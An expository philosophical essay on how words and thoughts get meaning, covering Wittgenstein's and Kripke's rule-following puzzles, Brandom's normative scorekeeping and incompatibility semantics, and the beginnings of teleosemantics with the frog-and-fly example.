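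It ought to be the case that English speakers say "red" when asked the color of a ripe tomato in good light. A toddler falls under this rule before she has the concept of a rule, or perhaps even of a color. Her parents do understand the rule and act on it, smiling when she calls the tomato red and correcting her when she calls a lime red. After enough of this, she answers correctly, without having had to understand the rule first. Her answers fit the rule because it guided her parents, not by coincidence. Later she will learn words like "wrong" and "should", criticize her own usage and perhaps teach a child of her own.

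Falling under such a rule cannot be enough for meaning something. A dog that has learned to sit on command also falls under an ought-to-be, and its trainer also had the rule in mind. On Sellars's account, the toddler differs from the dog because she acquires the rest of the language, including the ability to correct others. The account also assumes trainers who already speak and think. It explains how a community passes on its language but not how the first trainers came to speak and think, although a gradual history like that of the bees might help explain this.

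### The regress of interpretations

Ludwig Wittgenstein discussed a similar regress in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), mainly in sections 138 to 242, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022). He imagined a teacher who trains a pupil to continue number series. The teacher says "Add 2", and the pupil correctly writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on up to 1000, but then writes 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher objects, the pupil replies that he went on in the same way. He understood "Add 2" as other people might understand "Add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000, 6 up to 3000".

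If the teacher tells the pupil to do the same thing after 1000 as before it, the pupil will think he already did, because he can misinterpret "the same" just as he misinterpreted "Add 2". He could misinterpret the words of any further explanation too. Putting a formula or picture into his mind wouldn't help, because he could also apply that in different ways. If following a rule always required interpreting it first, each interpretation would need another, and nobody could ever settle what to write after 1000.

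Wittgenstein also argued that if any series can count as following "Add 2" on some interpretation, it can also count as breaking it on another, so there would be no difference between following the rule and breaking it. He concluded that there must be a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation, and that people show this grasp in what they call following or breaking the rule in actual cases. Someone who has grown up with signposts simply walks the way the arrow points. He thought this was possible only where people have a custom of using signposts.

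This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks of meaning as an inner sign that accompanies the outer one. Chisholm can avoid it, since he did not think thoughts are signs that need interpretation. But he then has to accept that a finite person can have a thought that settles what to write after every number in an endless series, and he has no explanation of how.

### "Plus" and "quus"

Saul Kripke pressed this question in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), where he set out Wittgenstein's argument as it had struck him. Suppose someone has done many sums but never with a number as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, she answers 125. A skeptic suggests that, given what she meant by "plus" in the past, she should have answered 5. Perhaps she meant a different function, which Kripke called *quus*. Sider, in *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, gives the definition:

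- *x* quus *y* = *x* + *y*, if *x* and *y* are both less than 57;
- *x* quus *y* = 5 otherwise.

Quus and plus give the same result for every sum she has ever done, so her past answers fit both. The skeptic agrees that 68 plus 57 is 125, but doubts that she meant plus. As Sanson explains in *Meaning and Rule-Following*, Kripke called this doubt "metalinguistic" because it concerns which function she meant by the word. Kripke allowed her to know everything about her past behavior and state of mind, and asked which of those facts made it true that she meant plus.

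She might say that she gave herself instructions for adding two numbers, which were to count out two heaps of marbles, push them together and count the result. But the skeptic can ask what she meant by "count". Perhaps she meant *quount*. Quounting a heap is the same as counting it, unless the heap was made by combining two heaps and at least one of them had 57 or more marbles, in which case the answer is 5. This is Wittgenstein's regress again, since her instructions need interpretation as much as "plus" did.

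She might instead appeal to her dispositions. She had never worked out 68 + 57 before today, but she would have said 125 if someone had asked her. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* lists three objections to this answer.

The objection from finitude is that her dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them, so she has no disposition to give their sum. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality* stress that there is nothing she would say, not just that nobody can find out what she would say. A function that differs from addition only for such numbers therefore fits her dispositions just as well. Appealing to what she would say if she had a much larger brain and lived forever doesn't help, because nobody knows what someone with such a brain would do, and to stipulate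 that she would add correctly is to assume that she meant addition.

The objection from systematic error is that people have dispositions to get things wrong. Someone who always forgets to carry a digit will give wrong answers to many sums. If people mean by "plus" whatever function they are disposed to compute, this person means some function other than addition and computes it perfectly. That can't be right, because he will usually accept correction when a friend points out the forgotten digit. A defender of dispositions could reply that this willingness helps fix what he means. The proposal is better, but people sometimes accept bad corrections, so the defender must say which corrections count without relying on what the person meant.

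Kripke's remaining, more controversial objection is that dispositions concern what a person *would* say, whereas meaning concerns what they *should* say. Anandi Hattiangadi argued in *Oughts and Thoughts* (2007) that meaning addition by "plus" makes 125 the correct answer without creating any obligation to give it, since someone might have good reason to lie. But even this weaker notion of correctness requires a difference between right and wrong answers, which is hard to derive from dispositions alone because people can be disposed to make systematic errors.

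The puzzle applies to thoughts as well as words, though Reiland, in a survey of the debate, takes its primary form to concern what gives an expression one meaning rather than another in a speaker's own language. A thought-first philosopher could answer that the speaker was thinking of addition and used "plus" for it. The skeptic would then ask what made her thought about addition rather than quaddition. So Kripke's argument removes much of the advantage that inner states seemed to have, but it doesn't show that public norms come first.

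Kripke found in Wittgenstein a *skeptical solution*, which gives up looking for a fact about the individual that constitutes her meaning. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, members of a community may say that a speaker means green by "green" if they see that her use agrees with theirs often enough. This explains when people may attribute meanings to one another but leaves unclear what makes their shared use correct. Olivia Sultanescu and Claudine Verheggen, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, complain that the solution "sheds little light, if any" on how expressions can have correct and incorrect applications. The community has also done only finitely many sums, so its agreement so far fits many functions, just as one person's answers do.

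### Machines and malfunctions

Kripke rejected the suggestion that a machine could settle what someone means by "plus". On this suggestion, someone could build an adding machine and say, "By 'plus' I mean whatever this machine computes," and its workings would seem to fix an answer for every pair of numbers. Kripke argued against this in a long footnote to his book and developed the point in lectures in 1984. Burgess (2016), in *Kripke on Functionalism*, reconstructs the argument from a transcript of one of the lectures.

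Burgess invents a rival to multiplication called *nultiplication*. It gives the ordinary product for numbers below a limit larger than the number of particles in the visible universe, and zero for anything else. No real machine will ever handle a number on which the two differ. It doesn't help to say that the machine would always give the product if it never broke down, because breaking down means failing to do what it is supposed to do, and physics alone doesn't determine what that is.

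Suppose a calculator outputs 5 for 68 + 57. An engineer may find a melted wire and explain exactly how it produced the 5. The wire is a fault if the calculator was meant to add, but it may be what makes the calculator work if it was meant to compute quus. According to Burgess, a machine malfunctions only relative to a program that someone takes it to be running. People tend to overlook this because they use machines designed for known purposes. A machine that "fell from the sky" would have no designer whose intentions could settle whether it was malfunctioning.

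A still simpler device raises the same problem. In *Kripke on functionalism and automata* (1987), Edward Stabler replied to Kripke that the standard account of what it is to compute a function need not be circular. His example, as Ramos-Díaz describes it in *A New Problem for Naturalizing Logico-Mathematical Knowledge?* (2026), is a conductor that sends out as many voltage pulses as it receives. Stabler said that it computes the identity function, which returns every number unchanged, because the laws of physics guarantee this behavior under normal conditions. Ramos-Díaz supposes that the conductor can't carry more than ten pulses and sends out none when it receives more. People on Earth might call it a limited device for computing identity, while people on another planet might call it a perfect device for computing "quidentity", which returns numbers up to ten unchanged and gives zero for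 larger ones. They could agree about every physical detail and still disagree about whether the device was working properly. Appealing to normal conditions doesn't help, since they would also disagree about which conditions are normal.

Ramos-Díaz concludes that because people really do reason mathematically, they must have abilities that go beyond anything physical. His example shows only that the physical facts about one isolated device leave its function open, whereas people have histories and learn arithmetic from others who correct them. He holds that the argument extends to any physical system, and perhaps it does, but a community of people correcting one another is different enough from such a device to need a separate argument. Kripke's skeptic would also dispute his premise that people definitely follow one rule rather than another.

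Kripke's point about machines is narrower and more secure. Whether a machine is malfunctioning depends on something besides its behavior and inner workings. For calculators, this is presumably the intentions of designers and users, which fits the views of Chisholm and Searle. But appealing to intentions does not explain what makes the designer's own thoughts concern addition.

### Explicit rules and mere regularities

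Robert Brandom, who develops Sellars's approach, concluded from these arguments in *Making It Explicit* (1994) that two views of norms are false. One, which he called *regulism*, is that all norms are explicit rules or principles, which people follow by understanding them. The other, which he called *regularism*, is that norms are just patterns in what people do.

Regulism fails because of Wittgenstein's regress. People can apply a rule well or badly, so if every norm were an explicit rule, they would need a second rule for applying the first, a third for applying the second, and so on. Lewis Carroll told a story with the same structure in 1895. A tortoise accepts *A*, and accepts that if *A* is true then *B* is true, but refuses to conclude *B*. Achilles persuades him to accept a further premise, that if both those claims are true then *B* must be true, but the tortoise still refuses. Adding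 more premises doesn't help, because the tortoise also needs to be able to draw a conclusion from them. Brandom infers that explicit rules depend on a practical ability to tell correct moves from incorrect ones, which people can have without stating any rule.

Regularism avoids this regress, since actions can fit a pattern without anyone understanding it. But it makes mistakes hard to explain. Any finite series of actions fits many patterns, so a new action that breaks one of them will fit another. The pupil who writes 1004 after 1000 breaks the pattern of adding 2, but fits the pattern of adding 2 up to 1000 and 4 afterwards. To call his answer a mistake, a regularist has to say which pattern he should have continued, and his earlier answers don't settle this. A similar question arises about language models, which developers train to reproduce patterns in text.

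A more promising version is based on patterns in how people *treat* behavior, so that an act is incorrect if the community tends to punish it. Speeding can then be wrong even if most drivers on a road do it, provided the police fine people for it. Simple regularism can't allow common behavior to be wrong in this way. But the community has punished only finitely many acts, so its punishments also fit many patterns, and it can punish the wrong person, as when a referee sends off an innocent player. Brandom concluded that describing a practice means saying what people in it treat as correct, and that this description cannot avoid normative words like "correct".

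Brandom wants his theory to cover thought as well as speech. In *Conceptual Content and Discursive Practice* (2015), he criticizes philosophers of language who leave the contents of thoughts for the philosophy of mind to explain, an excuse he calls "particularly lame". If the theory succeeds, it will explain the mental contents that Grice and Searle use to explain language.

### Haugeland's three bases

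John Haugeland's *The Intentionality All-Stars* (1990) compares this approach with its rivals by assigning philosophers positions on a baseball team. *Neo-Cartesians* such as Jerry Fodor, on first base, hold that inner symbols have original intentionality because they interact inside the mind in patterns that make sense on a suitable interpretation. *Neo-behaviorists* such as Dennett, on second base, look at how a whole creature interacts with its surroundings. They hold that if it gets food, avoids danger and generally acts as it would if it had certain beliefs and desires, then it has them.

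The third group, *neo-pragmatists* such as Brandom, looks for original intentionality in the practices of a community. Haugeland explained how such practices could arise among creatures that tend to imitate one another and to discourage behavior that differs from the group's. Over time their behavior would cluster into shared norms, including norms for using things. A hammer is for driving nails and a rook moves in straight lines because of such norms, and words are public equipment of the same general kind. All three groups find intentionality in a pattern that outsiders can study, unlike philosophers such as Horgan and Tienson, who start from conscious experience.

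Haugeland's story about conformity faces Brandom's objection to regularism, since a tendency to discourage certain behavior is itself a regularity. Haugeland later raised another objection to relying on social norms alone, which *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution* sets out. If being correct is just doing what the community endorses, what it endorses can't be wrong. But whole communities make mistakes about the world. Until the 1980s, most doctors blamed stress and stomach acid for ulcers that bacteria had caused, and a doctor who gave this explanation was following the standards of the profession. Haugeland wrote that for such claims to be objective, people must be able to make them properly and "still get their objects wrong".

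A neo-pragmatist can answer that a community's norms may require its members to give up an accepted claim when the evidence goes against it. Doctors did this when studies showed that antibiotics cured ulcers. Whether the diagnosis is right then depends on the bacteria, even though human practice makes it a claim about them. But this answer requires norms more complicated than a tendency to conform.

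### Whether norms need thinkers

Chisholm's more basic objection was that his opponents need words that refer to horses "independently of anyone's thoughts". It is hard to see how a community could give its words such a meaning unless its members were already thinking. Parents who correct a child for calling a lime red seem to believe that limes aren't red and want the child to say something else. Without any such beliefs or desires, their frowns would change the child's behaviour without correcting her, much as a burn teaches a child to avoid a stove.

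Sellars's distinction between the order of conceiving and the order of being answers part of Chisholm's objection. Sellars agreed that people in a linguistic community think, so he doesn't need to imagine norms among creatures with no minds. He can add that a child learns to speak and learns to think about limes at the same time. But the objection also concerns what makes the parents' reaction a *correction*. If it is a correction only because they believe that the child's word was wrong, the explanation of norms relies on a belief whose content norms were supposed to explain.

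A philosopher who puts practice first therefore needs to explain how speakers can treat a word as wrong in a way that takes more than conditioning but less than a belief that it is wrong. People seem to have such abilities. Someone can wince at a badly sung note without knowing its name or any musical theory. But Chisholm could reply that the listener must still hear the note as flat, and that hearing it this way is already a mental state about the note. Brandom's account of how speakers keep track of one another's commitments and entitlements is the most detailed attempt to describe such an ability without assuming mental content from the start.

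## Brandom's account of meaning as keeping track of commitments

Brandom thinks that people take on a responsibility whenever they make a claim, much as they do when they promise to feed a neighbor's cat. Brandom (2018), in *Inferentialism, Normative Pragmatism, and Metalinguistic Expressivism*, describes claiming as using one's authority to make oneself responsible. A shopkeeper who says that the shop opens at nine should be able to give a reason if someone doubts it, and a customer who finds the door locked at ten can complain. On this view, understanding the shopkeeper means knowing what her claim commits her to, what would entitle her to it and what is incompatible with it.

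A *commitment* is what a claim binds a speaker to, and *entitlement* is the speaker's right to make the claim. Speakers often have one without the other. A student who guesses that Budapest is the capital of Romania is committed to that claim but not entitled to it. Two claims are *incompatible* if commitment to one rules out entitlement to the other.

A person can take on a commitment without meaning to. Brandom's example in *Making It Explicit* is the shilling that British recruiting officers once gave to new soldiers. A man who took the coin had enlisted, even if the officer had tricked him in a tavern, and the army could treat him as a deserter if he went home. Similarly, a speaker who says "rats" when they have cats in mind is committed to a claim about rats until they correct it.

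### Keeping score of a conversation

Brandom holds that people in a conversation keep track of what each speaker is committed and entitled to, much as baseball fans keep track of balls and strikes. He adapted the comparison from the philosopher David Lewis. Listeners keep score by what they go on to accept, question or rely on, without having to write it down.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla are picking mushrooms. Ana holds up an orange one and says it's a chanterelle. Ben says it's a jack-o'-lantern, a poisonous mushroom that looks similar. Ana replies that it smells of apricots, as chanterelles do. Ben turns it over and points to its thin, blade-like gills. Chanterelles have only shallow ridges. Ana agrees that it has true gills and takes back her claim. Carla has said nothing, but she has been keeping score. Her score for Ana changes as follows.

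| Move | What Ana is committed to | What she is entitled to |
|---|---|---|
| Ana claims that it's a chanterelle | It's a chanterelle; it's edible | Both |
| Ben challenges her by saying that it's a jack-o'-lantern | It's a chanterelle; it's edible | Neither |
| Ana gives the smell as a reason | It's a chanterelle; it's edible; it smells of apricots | All three |
| Ana agrees that it has true gills | It's a chanterelle; it's edible; it smells of apricots; it has true gills | Only that it smells of apricots |
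| Ana takes back her first claim | It smells of apricots; it has true gills | Both |

Carla lists "It's edible" from the start, although Ana never said it, because she thinks anyone who calls a mushroom a chanterelle is committed to its being edible. She also treats Ana as entitled to her claim before Ana has defended it. Brandom thinks speakers usually have entitlement by default, because if every claim needed a defense before anyone could accept it, the defense would need its own defense too. Ben's challenge removes Ana's default entitlement. It also commits him to a claim of his own, and Carla keeps a score for him as well.

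When Ana accepts that the mushroom has true gills, she has two incompatible commitments. She is then entitled to neither, under the rules that MacFarlane (2009) illustrates with claims about boysenberries in *Pragmatism and Inferentialism*. Even though she can see the gills, nobody can rely on her for either claim until she gives one up. When she takes back the first claim, she regains her entitlement to the second.

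Carla uses three relations between claims to update the score. Calling the mushroom a chanterelle commits Ana to the claim that it is edible, so Brandom calls that step *commitment-preserving*. The smell entitles her to her claim without proving it, so the step from the smell to the claim is *entitlement-preserving*. The third relation is incompatibility, which holds between being a chanterelle and having true gills. For Brandom, a sentence's content consists in these relations to other sentences.

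None of these relations requires anyone to infer anything. Ana was committed to the mushroom's being edible, but once she had seen the gills, it made more sense to drop her claim than to conclude that she could eat the mushroom. MacFarlane adds that the score does not depend on how a speaker arrived at a claim. A speaker who is challenged for claiming that an apple is ripe might reply, "It's a Winesap and it's red." A listener who knows that red Winesaps are ripe will restore the speaker's entitlement, even if the speaker saw no connection between the claim and the reply. MacFarlane concludes that inferring has no official place in Brandom's inferentialism and that Brandom's relations are really rules for keeping score.

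The same feature gives an odd result for people who know less than the scorekeeper. The ancient Greeks called the evening star "Hesperus" and the morning star "Phosphorus", and both are the planet Venus. Suppose a shepherd who has never been awake before dawn is entitled to say that Hesperus is bright. By Brandom's rules, a modern scorekeeper who knows that the two are one planet should also treat him as entitled to say that Phosphorus is bright. MacFarlane observes that this makes it hard to maintain the connection between being entitled to a claim and having good grounds for it.

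### What a claim rules out

Brandom uses incompatibility to define a kind of entailment, most fully in *Between Saying and Doing* (2008). A claim *p* entails a claim *q* if and only if everything incompatible with *q* is also incompatible with *p*. In set notation, this condition is *I*(*q*) ⊆ *I*(*p*), where *I*(*p*) is the set of claims incompatible with *p*.

Suppose that a scarf is a single color all over and that people have only four words for its color. The incompatibilities are then:

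- *I*(scarlet) = {crimson, green}
- *I*(crimson) = {scarlet, green}
- *I*(red) = {green}
- *I*(green) = {scarlet, crimson, red}

Among the claims that a scarf is red, green, scarlet or crimson, "The scarf is red" excludes only the claim that it is green. "The scarf is scarlet" excludes that too, so "scarlet" entails "red". The reverse doesn't hold, because "scarlet" also excludes "crimson" and "red" does not. In terms of the score, a speaker who loses the right to call the scarf red also loses the right to call it scarlet, but a speaker who has to give up "scarlet" may still be entitled to "red".

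A word's content depends on which other words people have and which of them they treat as excluding it. If the language had no word for any shade of red except scarlet, "scarlet" and "red" would each exclude only "green". Each would then entail the other, and this rule could not distinguish their meanings.

The rule is more complicated than the four-color example suggests, because some claims conflict only in groups of three or more. Brandom's example is a piece of fruit that is a blackberry, red and ripe. Any two of these can be true together, but not all three, because ripe blackberries are black. The full definition therefore applies to sets of claims. It also covers only strict entailment. The smell of apricots is a good reason to think Ana's mushroom is a chanterelle, but it doesn't entail that, because a jack-o'-lantern could smell of apricots too if someone had dropped it in jam.

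Most philosophers would say that "red" and "green" are incompatible because a surface can't be both colors at once. Brandom needs to explain incompatibility without starting from truth, so he counts two claims as incompatible when a speaker committed to one can't be entitled to the other. This definition seems to make some claims incompatible even though they could both be true. For example, there could be life on Jupiter's moon Europa without anybody having evidence about it, but someone who accepts that nobody has such evidence isn't entitled to claim that there is life there. This suggests that the definition picks up some conflicts in what a person can reasonably say as well as conflicts between the contents of claims.

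### The parrot and the person

The rule also lets Brandom state more exactly Sellars's point about the parrot that squawks "red" at red things. Brandom points out that reliable responses like the parrot's are common in nature. Iron, for example, sorts places into two kinds by rusting in damp ones and not in dry ones, but nobody thinks it has a concept of dampness.

Suppose a parrot and a person both say "red" when shown a white scarf lit by a red lamp. The person will withdraw the claim on learning about the lamp, but the parrot will keep squawking "red" as long as the scarf looks red. If a trainer also teaches the parrot to squawk "green" at anything woolen, it may squawk both words at the same scarf and have no conflict to resolve. A scorekeeper could record "The scarf is red" for the parrot, but nothing the parrot did would depend on what that claim implies or rules out. For Brandom, the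 parrot has therefore not claimed that anything is red.

In the 2018 lectures, Brandom calls this the difference between labeling and describing. A warehouse worker who puts blue stickers on some boxes and yellow ones on others has labeled them, but nobody learns anything about a box from its sticker unless something follows from the color. If a blue sticker means that the contents are fragile, it describes the box, because people can conclude from it that they should not drop the box.

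Brandom connects this to a contrast between *sentience*, the awareness that people share with many animals, and *sapience*, the understanding shown in reasoning. A cat that is awake and in pain is sentient. A speaker is sapient because they can make claims that serve as reasons and that others can ask them to justify. So even if the parrot felt something when it looked at a red scarf, that would not be enough for it to claim that the scarf is red. Brandom therefore disagrees with philosophers such as Horgan and Tienson, who hold that the right conscious experience can be enough to give a state content.

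The parrot in the example is an easy case because it has been trained to do only one thing. The psychologist Irene Pepperberg spent many years training a gray parrot, Alex, who could often say whether two objects differed in color, shape or material. Alex did more with "color" than respond to colored things, though he did not defend his answers or ask others to defend theirs. Small children also make some inferences long before they can give reasons. Brandom can say that they are learning the practice and that adults treat them as participants from early on, but his contrast doesn't settle how much of the practice someone has to master before they mean anything.

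### Communities as the source of aboutness

Brandom ends the chain of interpreters with communities whose members keep track of one another's commitments, rather than with individual minds, as Chisholm and Searle did. In *Making It Explicit*, he holds that only creatures with a language have original intentionality, and that it belongs first to the community.

Ana's remark is about a mushroom because she takes part in a practice in which people treat such remarks as having certain consequences. Ben and Carla interpret her, she interprets them, and no outsider has to give their remarks meaning. Mutual recognition can create other kinds of standing in the same way. Settlers on empty land can come to own fields by respecting one another's fences, even if nobody owned anything there before.

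Brandom thinks that simpler systems have states with content only because others interpret them as having such states. A cat crouching beside a sofa acts as if it believes that there is a mouse underneath. But the cat can't give or ask for reasons, and on Brandom's view it has a belief with that content only because people explain its behavior as though it had commitments like theirs. Many people will find this hard to accept, because cats were hunting mice before anybody could interpret them. Brandom can accept that those cats perceived and chased mice while denying that they had, in their own right, states with the kind of content that a sentence expresses.

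A similar question arises about communities. Suppose an anthropologist visits a group of people and wants to know whether they are making claims or only exchanging noises. Brandom says that to interpret them as making claims, she has to keep score of them as she would of her neighbors. He concludes that regarding a group as having original intentionality is much the same as treating its members as people one could talk with. If so, it is less clear that their meaning is independent of her. The obvious reply is that she is recognizing something they were already doing, but Brandom then has to explain what they were doing without appealing to her recognition of it.

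### Whether scorekeepers already need thoughts

Carla treats Ana as committed to the claim that the mushroom is edible. We would naturally describe this as a belief Carla has about Ana and the mushroom. If it is a belief, Chisholm's objection that norms already depend on beliefs applies to scorekeeping too, and Brandom's account is circular.

Brandom replies that treating someone as committed is first of all something people do. He imagines a community where people may enter a certain hut only if they carry a particular kind of leaf. If the others beat anyone who enters without one, they are treating the entry as wrong, even if nobody can state the rule. In conversation, the treatment is usually milder. Carla might put the mushroom in her basket because Ana called it a chanterelle, repeat Ana's claim to someone else, or stop trusting Ana after a bad mistake.

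Communities can also punish people by changing what they are allowed to do. Someone who enters the hut without a leaf might lose the right to attend a festival. This sanction makes sense only within a further norm about who may attend, and the sanction for attending without permission might depend on another norm. Brandom accepts this. Since he rejects regularism, he appeals to when punishment is *correct* and doesn't try to reduce norms to a tendency to punish. His account therefore has norms at every level, and it aims to explain content in terms of norms without explaining norms in terms of anything else.

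A guard at the hut only has to tell who has a leaf and who doesn't. But permission to enter a hut isn't *about* anything, while a commitment to the claim that frogs are amphibians is about frogs. MacFarlane doubts that Brandom can get from permissions like the guard's to commitments that are about something. He distinguishes two kinds of pragmatism. *Weak pragmatism* is the view that concepts like meaning and truth get their significance from their connection with the use of language. *Strong pragmatism* is the view that such concepts can be defined entirely in terms of what people do and what they ought to do or may do.

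Strong pragmatism would give the best answer to the circularity objection, but it requires a definition of being committed to a claim. MacFarlane considers defining commitment to *p* as an obligation to assert *p*. This can't be right, because every claim has infinitely many consequences and nobody should try to assert them all. Defining it as an obligation to show, if challenged, that one is entitled to the commitment also fails, because no one could understand that obligation without already knowing what the commitment was.

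MacFarlane thinks Brandom's considered view is that a commitment is a status in a game, like a strike in baseball. A batter with three strikes is obliged to leave the plate, but a strike is not itself an obligation. People understand strikes by learning what counts as one and what follows from it. MacFarlane imagines players who write one another's claims in red and yellow columns in a notebook. They never use the words "commitment" and "entitlement", but they may punish anyone who has a sentence in the red column and not in the yellow one. They are playing Brandom's game, yet writing a sentence in someone's red column doesn't seem to amount to obliging that person to do anything.

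The remaining option is to start with the scorekeeper. Carla takes Ana to be committed to *p* if Carla thinks she may penalize Ana unless Ana is entitled to *p*. MacFarlane points out that this definition uses "entitled to *p*", which still needs explaining. He leaves open whether Brandom can explain it without circularity, and holds that the success of strong pragmatism depends on whether he can.

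Laurier (2009), in *Making "Reasons" Explicit*, raises a related objection. Brandom says that commitment and entitlement are analogous to obligation and permission, and Laurier argues that they can't be. One reason to agree is that people are often committed to claims they aren't entitled to, like the student who guesses "Budapest", whereas a rule that obliges people to do what it also forbids is defective. Laurier also doubts that commitment is normative at all. If it isn't, then perhaps Ana is committed to the mushroom's being edible simply because that follows from what she said. The content of her words would then explain her commitment, but Brandom wants to explain content in terms of commitments.

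Another gap lies between treating something as meaningful and its being meaningful. Lionel Shapiro notes that Brandom promises an account of what people do when they take a claim to have a certain content, modeled on pragmatist accounts of what people do when they call a claim true. Such an account could accurately describe what people do when they take a claim to have that content without explaining what makes them correct to do so. Brandom again answers that correctness depends on norms, so he needs those norms to be in force before anyone describes them.

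The circularity in Brandom's definitions does not by itself defeat his account. The rules of baseball define "strike", "ball" and "out" partly in terms of one another, and people learn the three terms together. But umpires can already see pitches and understand rules. If scorekeepers had to consult a rulebook, as MacFarlane's players do, the regress of rules would begin again, so Brandom needs them to have a practical skill that doesn't depend on understanding rules. That skill would have to be considerable, since Carla has to remember who said what, connect each remark with many others and adjust her expectations when someone takes a remark back. A thought-first philosopher will say that anyone who can do this already has beliefs about the speakers.

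Brandom can coherently accept that scorekeepers have complicated inner states while denying that those states have the content of sentences before the practice exists. His account then doesn't start from the content of beliefs, but it still assumes some aboutness, since even the guard at the hut has to notice the leaf. Brandom therefore has a better case for saying that sentence-like content depends on social norms than for saying that all aboutness does.

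A philosopher could also agree with Brandom that norms of use come first but reject inferentialism, holding instead that a sentence's content is the condition under which it is true. Brandom stresses that inferring is something people do, but MacFarlane replies that asserting is too, and that truth is in some sense a standard for assertions. Davidson explained meaning through truth conditions while holding that the concept of truth gets its significance from its role in making sense of what people say and do.

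### How everyone can be wrong

People in parts of central and eastern Europe used to cook and eat the brown roll-rim, a common woodland mushroom. In 1944 the German mycologist Julius Schäffer died after eating it, and doctors later found that it can cause the immune system to destroy red blood cells. Suppose that, before then, everyone in a village accepted that roll-rims were safe to eat, because they had learned this from their parents and had eaten the mushrooms without obvious harm. Every scorekeeper in the village would have treated every speaker as entitled to the claim, even though it was false. Brandom therefore faces Haugeland's question of how a whole community can be wrong by norms that its own attitudes created.

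In *Facts, Norms, and Normative Facts*, a reply to the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, Brandom calls skepticism about his answer understandable and names the three things the answer depends on. One is the difference between commitment and entitlement. The villagers had good reasons by their own standards, but being entitled to a claim doesn't make it true.

The answer also depends on the difference between taking on a commitment and attributing one to somebody else. A doctor who knows about roll-rims can report what a villager called Greta believes in two ways. She can say, "Greta believes that roll-rims are safe to eat," which Greta would accept. Or she can say, "Greta believes, of a mushroom that can destroy her red blood cells, that it is safe to eat." Philosophers call the second report *de re*, meaning that it concerns the thing itself. The doctor takes the description of the mushroom from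 her own commitments and the rest from Greta's. This lets her distinguish between what Greta thinks follows from her claim and what, as far as the doctor can tell, really follows.

Every scorekeeper can distinguish between being right and seeming right for every speaker, and others can do the same for the scorekeeper. In Brandom's picture nobody, including the community as a whole, has the final authority over claims that an umpire has over calls in baseball. All scorekeepers share the distinction, even when they disagree about where it falls.

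The remaining element is perception and action. When a villager eats roll-rims and collapses, the others see it and become committed to "The mushrooms made him ill", which is incompatible with what they had all accepted. Their practice determines what the words mean, but not who falls ill.

In *Articulating Reasons* (2000), Brandom also uses incompatibility to argue that a claim about the world differs in content from any claim about what people accept. "Half the village refuses to eat roll-rims" is incompatible with "Everyone in the village accepts that roll-rims are safe", but not with "Roll-rims are safe". Conversely, "Roll-rims can kill people" is incompatible with their being safe, but not with everyone in the village accepting that they are. So neither claim entails the other, and the villagers can all accept something false.

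This works well for the visiting doctor but less well for the villagers. If Greta says that roll-rims can kill people, she is no longer entitled to say "All of us here accept that they're safe", because she has just shown that she doesn't. For her, any claim incompatible with their being safe also seems incompatible with everyone's accepting that they are. By Brandom's rule, "All of us here accept that they're safe" would then entail "They're safe". The problem arises, as in the example of life on Europa, because Brandom defines incompatibility by what a speaker can be entitled to. Greta can escape it by switching to the past tense and saying, "We all accepted that they were safe, and we were wrong." Brandom could avoid it with a definition that better separated a claim's content from the circumstances of making it, but he would have to provide that definition without relying on truth.

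Suppose the villagers had died out in a flood before anyone became ill or studied the mushroom. Brandom can still say that their claim was false, because what the mushroom does to blood doesn't depend on anyone's keeping score. It is harder for him to explain why their word "safe" ruled out a slow, hidden danger when none of them had ever treated it as doing so. They might have withdrawn the claim if they had learned about the danger, but people can react badly to new evidence, so Brandom has to say that they *ought* to have withdrawn it, by norms that went beyond anything they had done or thought.

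## Correctness set by function or by interpretation

A heart that stops beating has failed to perform its function, even though it has no thoughts and doesn't give reasons. If brain states and signals can fail in the same way, some standards of correctness depend neither on earlier thoughts nor on a practice of giving reasons. Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske developed this idea in the 1980s, and philosophers now call it *teleosemantics*. According to *Mental representation, naturalism, and teleosemantics*, the aim is to show how the internal states of a wholly physical agent could represent the world "as a matter of objective fact". Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson instead looked for the standard in how an interpreter makes sense of what a creature does.

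### What a signal is for

In *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), Millikan explained a thing's function by its history. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but their function is to pump blood because that is what helped animals with hearts survive. A thing can have a function it rarely performs. Most sperm never reach an egg, but their function is still to fertilize one. Millikan can therefore distinguish what a thing usually does from what it should do, a distinction Brandom thought mere regularities could not provide.

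Millikan distinguished the producer of a signal from its consumer to explain how a signal with a function can be about something. David Papineau's *Teleosemantics* illustrates this with monkeys that have different alarm calls for different predators. They run into trees when they hear the leopard call, look up when they hear the eagle call, and look down when they hear the snake call. Looking up protects a monkey only if there is an eagle, so the eagle call is true only if there is one. A monkey that gives the eagle call when a branch falls has made a mistake, whatever its mental state.

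Dretske began with the signal's causes and argued in *Explaining Behavior* (1988) that an inner state can acquire a function through learning. Suppose a jay eats a monarch butterfly, gets sick, and afterwards leaves monarchs alone. An inner state that had only accompanied the sight of monarchs now controls what the jay eats, and it does so because of what it indicates. Suppose the jay then refuses a viceroy, a different butterfly that looks much like a monarch. The state has failed if its function is to indicate monarchs, but not if its function is to indicate orange butterflies with black veins.

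### The frog and the pellet

Frogs are the standard example of this difficulty. In 1959 Jerome Lettvin and colleagues reported nerve fibers in the frog's eye that respond strongly to small dark objects moving across its view. In a pond these are mostly flies, which the frog catches with its tongue. But a frog will also snap at a lead pellet tossed past it, and it seems to have mistaken the pellet for a fly. A theory based on correlation alone can't explain why this is a mistake, because the fibers respond to pellets as reliably as to flies. Teleosemantics can explain it, since frogs have these fibers because they helped earlier frogs catch flies.

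However, the fibers also helped earlier frogs catch food and hit small, dark, moving things. Millikan's theory favors the view that the signal represents food, because the frog's stomach ultimately benefits from the signal only if the thing is nutritious. Karen Neander held that the signal represents something small, dark and moving, because that is what the frog's visual system can pick out. On her view, a frog that snaps at a pellet has seen correctly but been unlucky. So the disagreement over what the signal represents is also a disagreement over whether the frog has made an error.

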